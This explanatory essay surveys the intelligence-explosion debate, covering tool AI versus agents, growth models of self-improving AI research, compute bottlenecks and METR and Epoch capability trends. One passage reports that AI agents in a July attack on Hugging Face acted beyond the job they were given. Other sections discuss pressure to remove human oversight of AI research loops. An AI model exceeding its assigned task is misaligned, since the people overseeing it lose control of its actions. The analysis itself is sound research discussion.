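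MIRI also answers the argument from unusually clever people by arguing that all humans have brains of about the same size and design, so we can infer little from the small differences between them about what a very different brain could do. The cleverest chimpanzee does not build rockets, but that doesn't show that humans can't. As for culture, human Go masters learn from centuries of recorded games and from strong opponents. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human master.

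The Go example proves less than MIRI wants it to. A computer can play millions of games of Go at little cost, and the rules determine who won. A program that designs AI systems has to run experiments on expensive machines, and the results are often hard to interpret. Chollet was right that progress depends on surroundings as well as brains. But even if everyone agreed on a single scale of intelligence, they could still disagree about how much bottlenecks in those surroundings would slow down an AI that does research.

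Chollet also argued that no individual can build an AI more capable than a human, because that takes a whole civilisation working over generations. He expected that a superhuman AI would likewise contribute to the common effort but could not produce its successor alone. MIRI replied that AlphaGo Zero had surpassed everything human civilisation had achieved at Go. An AI company can also run many copies of one model, so a single machine would not have to build the successor alone.

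In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people change history, and he saw little use in treating computers as a new species. But he thought science was accelerating because scientists use its results to make better tools, which doesn't require a machine that resembles a person. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers.

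The lack of a single scale of intelligence matters less than Riemer, Peter and Chollet suppose, because Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, requires only skill at AI research. Drexler divides that research into tasks such as inventing training methods, writing tests for models, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these tasks requires universal competence, so a collection of specialised programs could do them all.

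### Large models as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 paper in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Each of these lets people use information that others have gathered, and some also compress it. The price of copper, for example, summarises what thousands of producers and customers know and want, so a buyer doesn't have to know anything about mines or shipping.

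A large model does something similar with text and images. It stores an imperfect summary of what people have written and can rearrange that summary in new ways, for instance by turning an argument into verse. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025) wrote more bluntly on his own site that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". *AI as Social Technology*, which he wrote with Farrell, describes it as a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

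Farrell and colleagues think that comparing AI to print and markets suggests a greater possible impact, because print and markets helped transform whole societies in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They allow that other artificial systems might one day seek the truth and form goals as humans do, but they deny that making present models larger will produce such systems.

On this account, a model that summarises human writing should do best where its training data are plentiful, and worst where a situation is rare or new. Some of the discoveries that people credited to AI in November 2026 fit this prediction quite well. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists one in which a historian used a model to identify, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. If the identification is right, the model probably connected pieces of evidence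 that people had already recorded but never put together. Farrell and colleagues had thought that models might find patterns in human knowledge that no single person could see.

The proofs of the Riemann and quasi-Riemann hypotheses are harder to reconcile with the claim that AI only reorganises what people already know. If these proofs only rearrange known axioms and theorems, so does every proof by a human mathematician. And if reorganising knowledge includes settling questions that people had failed to answer for more than a century, the claim rules out little, and certainly not discoveries in AI research.

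Farrell and colleagues also describe the later stage of training as based on human ratings, and leave out training on tasks whose results can be checked. On those tasks, a model can learn a method that works even if no one has written it down. The model still starts from human writing, as any student does, but is no longer limited to it. Although "information retrieval" fairly described much of what people did with chatbots in 2025, it is a poor description of this kind of training.

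Even a purely cultural technology could speed up research. Farrell and colleagues themselves observe that modern science depended on fast mail, coffee houses, journals and peer review, and they think AI could accelerate science too. Their comparison is most useful for questions about society, such as whether models will make culture more uniform, or how writers will earn a living when others distribute their work cheaply. It has little to do with whether each model will help researchers build the next one faster.

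### Bounded services and the pull towards agents

Other people hope to design AI systems so that they remain tools. Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced the phrase "tool AI" in 2011, used Google Maps as his example. The program calculates which route scores best and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculating from the acting and leave out the acting.

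Drexler described what an economy of such systems might look like and called it comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, with limited resources and a definite end. In his standard example, a translation program might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to do its job perfectly, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Other services would design aircraft or plan experiments. One would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could learn to do anything, even though no single machine in it could.

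Drexler thought a takeoff could happen under this model, though people sometimes treat the model as a reason not to expect one. He reasoned that if AI can gradually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research. As it takes over more of them, AI research speeds up, and so does the automation of whatever remains. He called this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and saw no obvious limit to its pace. He also thought people had become complacent because they usually assumed that an explosion must wait for an agent that rewrites itself, and he gave Chollet's essay as an example.

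Drexler promised that people could keep control of AI systems. Engineers can test a fixed product before they release it. People can keep strategic decisions for themselves, because these seldom have to be made in seconds, which leaves time to weigh a machine's advice first.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern doubts that people would keep limiting AI systems to the role of tools. His first reason is economic. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. The better the program gets, the more the firm gains by removing the supervisor. People also get worse at supervising when they rarely need to step in. In chess contests that allowed players to consult programs, the human partner helped at first, but from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as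 a misplaced click.

Gwern's second reason is that acting helps a system learn. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients required for a trial of fixed size. Similarly, a program that can choose its own data and experiments will usually learn more from the same effort than one that can't. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, and it ignores the harm the agent does when it acts badly. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may delay the shift from tools to agents.

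*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, argues that companies sell agents because customers want them. In 2026 that economic pressure is easy to see. Drexler was still partly right. Four years after his 2019 report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his picture of how people develop and organise AI fitted reality quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had expected. Companies still release fixed versions of their models and sell them by the task. But one general model now does work that a reader of that report might have expected to be divided among many specialised programs.

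The attack on Hugging Face in July shows what can go wrong with an agent whose goals come from outside it. According to The Week, Riemer and Peter blamed the attack on a gross security failure at OpenAI and saw no emerging superintelligence in it. They may well be right on both counts. But people who call something a tool usually mean that it stays within the job they gave it, and these agents did not. "Tool" is a misleading word for such a system, whether or not it has a mind. The attack is evidence about control, but it is very little evidence about how fast AI will improve.

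### How strong a loop of tools would have to be

Tools can help make better tools, as when a smith uses a good hammer to make a better one. Chollet emphasized similar loops, such as manufacturing robots that help make better manufacturing robots and investors who use their profits to earn more. Since these loops have not exploded, he saw no reason to expect an explosion from AI. MIRI answered that loops can differ enormously in speed, and gave the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon as an example. Such a reaction grows if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split, and dies out if it causes fewer. Uranium is not an agent, so that average alone determines whether the reaction runs away.

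Showing that an AI system is a tool does not show that it cannot take part in a runaway loop of AI research. The tool argument can support a more limited conclusion, which is that if people keep a necessary part of the research for themselves, the time they need limits how fast the loop can run. If human judgement took up a tenth of the time in each research cycle, speeding up the rest could not make the cycle more than ten times faster. That would rule out unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speedup would still be drastic.

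People may not keep that role, either. Gwern expects competition to push them out. Drexler would let basic AI research run with little human guidance and reserve close supervision for the products people use. The two disagree about safety, but neither expects a human to approve every step of the research.

A skeptic who wants to rule out runaway AI improvement needs an argument about the strength of the feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Ramez Naam accepts that this loop already exists, but estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

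## Diminishing returns in the self-improvement loop

Naam's estimate assumes that one can calculate how strong the loop is. Economists have a model for this, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general and which several groups have since applied to AI. In the AI version, better software adds to the research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort to find. Progress speeds up if the effort grows faster than the difficulty and slows down if it grows more slowly.

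### Effort against difficulty

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary laboratory where AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. At first the computers can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs.

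If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two AIs need three months to write the six and four AIs need four and a half months to write the eighteen. Progress slows down because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so that the second one takes three, ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the work. The doublings then last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

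The general form of the model is

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β).

A is the efficiency of the software, L is the research effort, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, the rate rises only 1.41 times because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given research staff can achieve.

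While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire researchers. If AI does all of it, L rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

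| λ | β | r = λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 times | 6, 8.5, 12, 17, 24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 |

With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, progress slows but never quite stops. Growth is exponential only when the two exponents match exactly, as when both are 1. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, infinitely many doublings take only about 3.4 times as long as the first one, or roughly 20 months. No real laboratory can do that, so the model must break down before then. One reason, given in Forethought's later paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to go around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs take time, so a real loop could grow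 faster than exponentially for a while without reaching infinity at any finite date.

The ratio r, λ divided by β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, a fully automated loop speeds up, but r alone doesn't determine how quickly. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, r is again 2, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71 times.

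A self-improvement loop can produce large gains even as it slows. Forethought considers a fully automated laboratory that starts with a doubling time of one month and has an r of 0.7. Each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last, yet its software improves roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Chips and the search for r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that they are. It compares the rate of progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. Chip density had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, as Moore's law says, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start. The paper also finds falling research productivity in agriculture and medicine, and estimates that research productivity in the American economy as a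 whole halves about every thirteen years.

In the growth model, the chip figures that skeptics often cite against the singularity count in its favor. Over about 43 years, chip density doubled some 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, so r is about 5. Chip progress stayed steady because better chips didn't do the research on their successors, so companies had to keep hiring people. Bloom and colleagues' results for the whole economy, however, imply an r of only about a third. Ideas getting harder to find shows that β is above zero, but the case against runaway growth requires β to be larger than λ.

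Because r varies so much between fields, it has to be estimated separately for AI. Forethought uses several estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in the efficiency of algorithms with the number of researchers working on them.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
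| Learning Atari games and similar tasks from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson conclude that r for AI software is probably above 1, relying mainly on image recognition, where the plausible range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. That is a reasonable reading, but a count of researchers is a poor measure of research effort. Researchers also had far more computing power by the end of the period. If the extra compute produced some of the gains, these estimates overstate what more researchers could achieve on a fixed number of machines. The image-recognition figure also concerns the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the imaginary laboratory depends on the computing power needed to run one.

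*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts both staff and experimental compute as research effort. Based on earlier studies, it assumes that the efficiency of language models triples every year, as do staff and experimental compute, which makes r exactly 1. That exact value deserves little weight, because another study it cites has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2.1. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r.

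Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own growth model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes runaway self-improvement less likely but doesn't rule it out, as the chip figures show.

### Objections from philosophers and computer scientists

Philosophers had argued about the same balance without estimating it. Chalmers defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion with his proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad doubts that this stays true for long. He cites the chip figures and adds that any part of the process AI can't speed up may slow the rest, and that engineers are approaching physical limits on transistor size. He also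 notes that ability has often grown much more slowly than hardware. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. He concludes that the claim of an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and needs stronger evidence than its defenders have supplied.

The chip figures are weaker evidence for Thorstad than they look, for the reason given above. His argument about how long fast growth would have to last is stronger. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, and even a reliable estimate of r today would be a poor guide to r after the eighth doubling, because laboratories may make the easy improvements early.

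An essay published by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, applies a chess-like pattern to Good's loop. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, then its level after time T grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The essay calls this kind of diminishing return very plausible for machine design but admits that nobody knows whether it applies. The example still refutes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

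Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, offered six arguments in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered them in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Walsh first repeats Vinge's point that a dog with a faster brain still won't play chess. Yampolskiy answers that speed is still part of intelligence. Walsh also sees no reason why the human level should be a tipping point. The natural reply is that the tipping point is the ability to do AI research, which so far only humans have had at a high level.

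Walsh's most useful argument distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to improve that skill. A program could become a superb translator without learning anything about how to design translation programs. This is a good objection to treating any rise in a test score as progress in self-improvement. It is weaker against systems that companies train specifically to write and test AI software.

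Walsh's other three arguments are that returns diminish, that intelligence may have fundamental limits, and that some problems are too complex for any computer. Yampolskiy's general answer is that machines might go far beyond people before any of these limits mattered. That may be true, but Walsh already accepted that machines might become more intelligent than people. He doubted that they would do so by runaway growth, and even if the limits are far off, it doesn't follow that progress towards them will speed up. Despite the papers' opposing titles, Yampolskiy reached similar conclusions to Walsh's and mainly gave a singularity a higher probability.

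Sebastian Benthall, an information scientist, made a more technical argument in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) about how far a machine could improve its predictions by rewriting itself. In his model, the machine starts with a degree of belief in each of many hypotheses and revises these beliefs by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Rewriting its own code can make the calculation faster or more accurate, but only until the calculation is as good as the hardware allows. The machine could also adopt better starting beliefs, but it cannot know which ones are better without new evidence. Further improvement then requires more data or hardware from outside the machine.

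Benthall is right that no program can extract more from a set of data than the data contain, but a program may be very far from that limit. In fields where a computer can check the answer, a laboratory can also use computing power to generate new data, as DeepMind did by having AlphaGo Zero play against itself. Benthall's argument is strongest where evidence has to come from patients, customers or physical experiments. For AI research itself, hardware is a more pressing limit than data.

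### What happens when researchers multiply and computers do not

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. If AI supplied a million capable researchers and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. Or they might choose their experiments so carefully, or learn so much from small ones, that they hardly needed more chips.

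Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The table shows total research effort, starting at 1, for a laboratory whose labour grows while its compute stays fixed. It uses a standard formula that weights the two inputs equally.

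| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, adding labour can never raise effort above a fixed ceiling, which is 2 in this example. If σ is above 1, effort has no ceiling, because enough labour can make up for a shortage of other inputs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this into the growth model. When σ is above 1, a software-only loop still explodes if λ is larger than β. When σ equals 1, labour's weight in research reduces λ, so an explosion requires ideas to stay easier to find. When σ is below 1, the loop explodes only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find in percentage terms. In that case human researchers could have produced an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

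They then estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Here σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so if the two can easily replace each other, firms should have bought much more compute per employee. The estimate is 2.58, which means that researchers and compute are very good substitutes.

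Whitfill and Wu also try a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. Those models have grown so fast that one such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. This version all but excludes an explosion, although the other version leaves room for one using the same firms and years.

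The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and Whitfill and Wu had to piece together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. Without direct figures for research compute, they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

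Whitfill and Wu hold the ratio constant, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments each firm could run never changed. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the −0.10 estimate, though an error in the ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed the same throughout. A weakness of the higher estimate is that it comes from years when people did nearly all the research. Whether a firm with cheap chips buys more of them per employee is weak evidence about what ten thousand times as much AI labour could do with the firm's existing chips.

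An experiment would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make a similar case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, writing that experts disagree wildly about whether AI research could explode. Such an experiment would use up expensive compute, which gives laboratories a reason not to volunteer.

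### Other inputs that can run short

Some improvements may only work at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either its algorithmic efficiency or its compute, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but further efficiency gains add nothing until compute grows. Nobody thinks real models follow this formula, but there is evidence for a milder version. One study they cite found that the efficiency of language models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

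AI may also improve only some of the processes involved in training a model. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the processes that AI has not improved limit it. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models will become central to AI development but expects friction to add up, with more loss and repetition as companies put more agents and compute into a problem. In the growth model, this means a low λ. The prediction is plausible because large human teams have the same trouble, but Lambert's argument doesn't establish a value for λ.

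The time it takes to run tests also limits how much intelligence can speed up research. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates researchers who choose which hypothesis to test next. An ordinary researcher picks the best one a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random, while a perfect one always picks the best. Even when almost every random pick is useless, the perfect researcher is at most ten times as fast, because both still have to run the tests. When Luuk made each test a hundred times longer, as in a physical laboratory, the perfect researcher needed 902 units of time instead of about 9. The limit depends on his assumption that intelligence can't make a test shorter or unnecessary, and he accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital work. AI research is digital, but a training run that takes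 weeks is more like a physical test.

Money can relieve some of these shortages. Better models bring in revenue, which companies spend on more chips and data to make better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this wider loop in their theory but leave it out of their main calculation, partly because it is slower. The loop can also run into obstacles unrelated to research. They cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

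### How strong the loop looked in September 2026

Unlike the imaginary laboratory, where AI does all the research, today's laboratories use AI for only part of it. Doubling the software's efficiency therefore less than doubles their research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask how large the increase is.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. In the past, doubling efficiency has added about 4.5 points. Since they set r at 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles the research effort, which is about 15 percent more effort per point.

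To see how close Anthropic comes to 15 percent a point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues also think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They add that research output tends to rise by less than engineers' productivity, because labour is only part of what research requires.

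This result is best understood as an average for the recent past, and the current return may be higher. If the entire gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, it would amount to about 19 percent per point, and the loop would already be past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

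Naam uses the same model to chart the loop's strength but is more pessimistic, since he thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Much of the difference could come from the assumed productivity gain. Technical workers in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains instead of a fourfold one, the loop would have to be about three and a half to seven times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

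Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of its own research. During the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models completed without human help 86 percent of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks that take people three hours. Naam adds that Anthropic's models collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the company's research tasks, but that Anthropic reported no task that a model completed autonomously.

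These records are good evidence that AI could not yet run a laboratory by itself, but weaker evidence of how strong the loop is. A model that needs help every 15 minutes can still double a researcher's output, and the loop depends on that extra research, whoever supervises it. Naam grants that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, so the gap between 15 minutes and three hours is only a rough guide to how much harder real research is. He also expects diminishing returns to prevent runaway self-improvement even after AI can do the research alone, unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

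Both estimates were soon out of date. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Naam had published his estimate on 27 September. The current version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper is dated 15 September, though METR (2026) had published a note on it by two of its authors in July.

### Davidson's reassessment

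A few days after METR's report, Tom Davidson, who had co-written the 2025 estimate of r, reassessed the self-improvement loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He is now much more confident that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating.

Davidson divides the loop into three stages. In the first, better models supply more research labour. He thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in capability has recently led to a large increase in the useful work AI does.

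At the second stage, extra labour has to produce extra research effort, and a shortage of compute would show up here. Progress had roughly doubled in speed even though compute had not started growing faster. Davidson concludes that this rules out some economists' strong view that faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. If he is right, Whitfill and Wu's estimate of a σ near zero cannot describe current research well.

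He doesn't think it rules out a bottleneck that appears later, and a variation on the earlier example shows why. If σ is 0.5 but compute has a weight of only one-fifth, research effort doubles when labour rises to 2.7 times its original level and quadruples at 16 times, but no amount of labour can raise it more than fivefold. A laboratory that had only reached the first doubling would see little sign of this ceiling. Davidson also points out that some algorithms may work only on larger training runs, in which case progress would slow if training compute stopped growing. He counts METR's judgement that it could foresee no bottlenecks as evidence against this, but still considers compute bottlenecks plausible.

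At the third stage, research effort turns into better models. Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent progress came from methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), that made improvements easier to find. If extra AI labour didn't cause the recent speed-up, then ordinary research effort must be yielding more than people thought, which also strengthens the loop.

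This reasoning is sound if progress did speed up and faster compute growth was not the cause. Davidson relies on METR for both points, and METR used data that Anthropic has not published. He doesn't find the evidence overwhelming and thinks a fully automated loop could still either accelerate or fade. Even if it does not accelerate, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and he doubts society could cope with that.

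## Telling steady progress from a takeoff in AI capability

Davidson's case for a stronger loop starts from the observation that Anthropic's models have lately improved about twice as fast as before. This speedup could be the start of a takeoff, in which AI capability grows much faster than its earlier trend, or an ordinary burst of progress after a good idea or a round of hiring. Researchers have several tests for telling the two apart, but the tests can give conflicting results on the same data.

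### Jumps, slopes and doubling times

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if the record length for a ship had been growing by a metre a year, and a shipyard then launched a ship 50 metres longer than the record, that would be a jump of about 50 years. In 2020 the group reported ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that had each caused a jump of more than 100 years in some trend.

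This test suits single inventions, but it would miss a takeoff made up of many small improvements that came faster and faster, since none of them would have to stand out. For AI, commentators usually look at the slope of a trend, or how much capability models gain in a year. The table shows three ways the gain could double in the second year, with the first year's gain set at 1.

| Capability gained each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
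| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden jump, then the old pace | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One-off doubling of pace | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Compounding acceleration | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

After two years, nobody could tell the rows apart, however good the measurements. The rows differ from the third year, and by the end of the fourth the total gains are 5, 7 and 15. Only the bottom row shows a runaway, but the middle row still brings nearly twice as much progress over the four years as the old pace would have.

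A third test is whether doubling times keep shrinking, as they would in a runaway. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb for estimating doubling times from the slope of the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points on the ECI corresponded to one doubling in the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. A rise of 15 points a year therefore corresponds to a doubling every four months, and a rise of 30 points a year to a doubling every two months.

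Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. The threshold works as an early warning. A one-off, AI-driven doubling of pace would meet both conditions, so a company could cross the threshold without ever entering a takeoff.

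### How Epoch and METR score a model

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over many years, because old tests become too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. Epoch AI gets around this by assuming that each model has an ability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, such that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A program then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

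Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2. Models with abilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. A model at 170 would score less than two percentage points higher than the model at 160, so a few faulty questions could hide the difference between them. Engineers call a benchmark saturated once models get nearly everything right, and its scores are then little help in telling which model is better.

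Epoch found that the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst writes that this acceleration came at least 18 months before coding models were good enough to help researchers much. If so, the rate has already nearly doubled once for reasons that had little to do with AI improving AI. Popst suspects that companies had started to scale up expensive new methods from a very low base, which brings fast gains for a while. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning and predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

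METR's time horizon measures capability in hours instead of points. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success based on how long a task takes people. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

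METR's figure for GPT-5 is easy to misread. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its professionals start each task without background knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knew the project might need far less time.

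In January METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A takeoff would produce shrinking doubling times like these, but part of the change comes from the choice of tasks. METR had just replaced some of its tasks, and with the old set the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. In METR's original 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic one.

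METR then ran short of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a result of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. An interval that wide could easily hide a doubling. Since May, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set.

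Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that METR would have plenty of room left if it required 80 or 95 percent success, and that users care about reliability. He is right about users, but reliability matters less for detecting a takeoff, because METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived. A computer scores them, they involve no other agents, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. These faults affect the number of hours more than the trend, since every model faces the same tasks, but they would also distort the trend if models were improving more slowly at messy work than at these tasks.

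METR has since added harder tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, no shorter than the 89 days METR estimated in January. Because the tasks have changed, the comparison is loose and doesn't show that progress has slowed. Still, the best public evidence in November showed fast exponential growth without a further fall in the doubling time.

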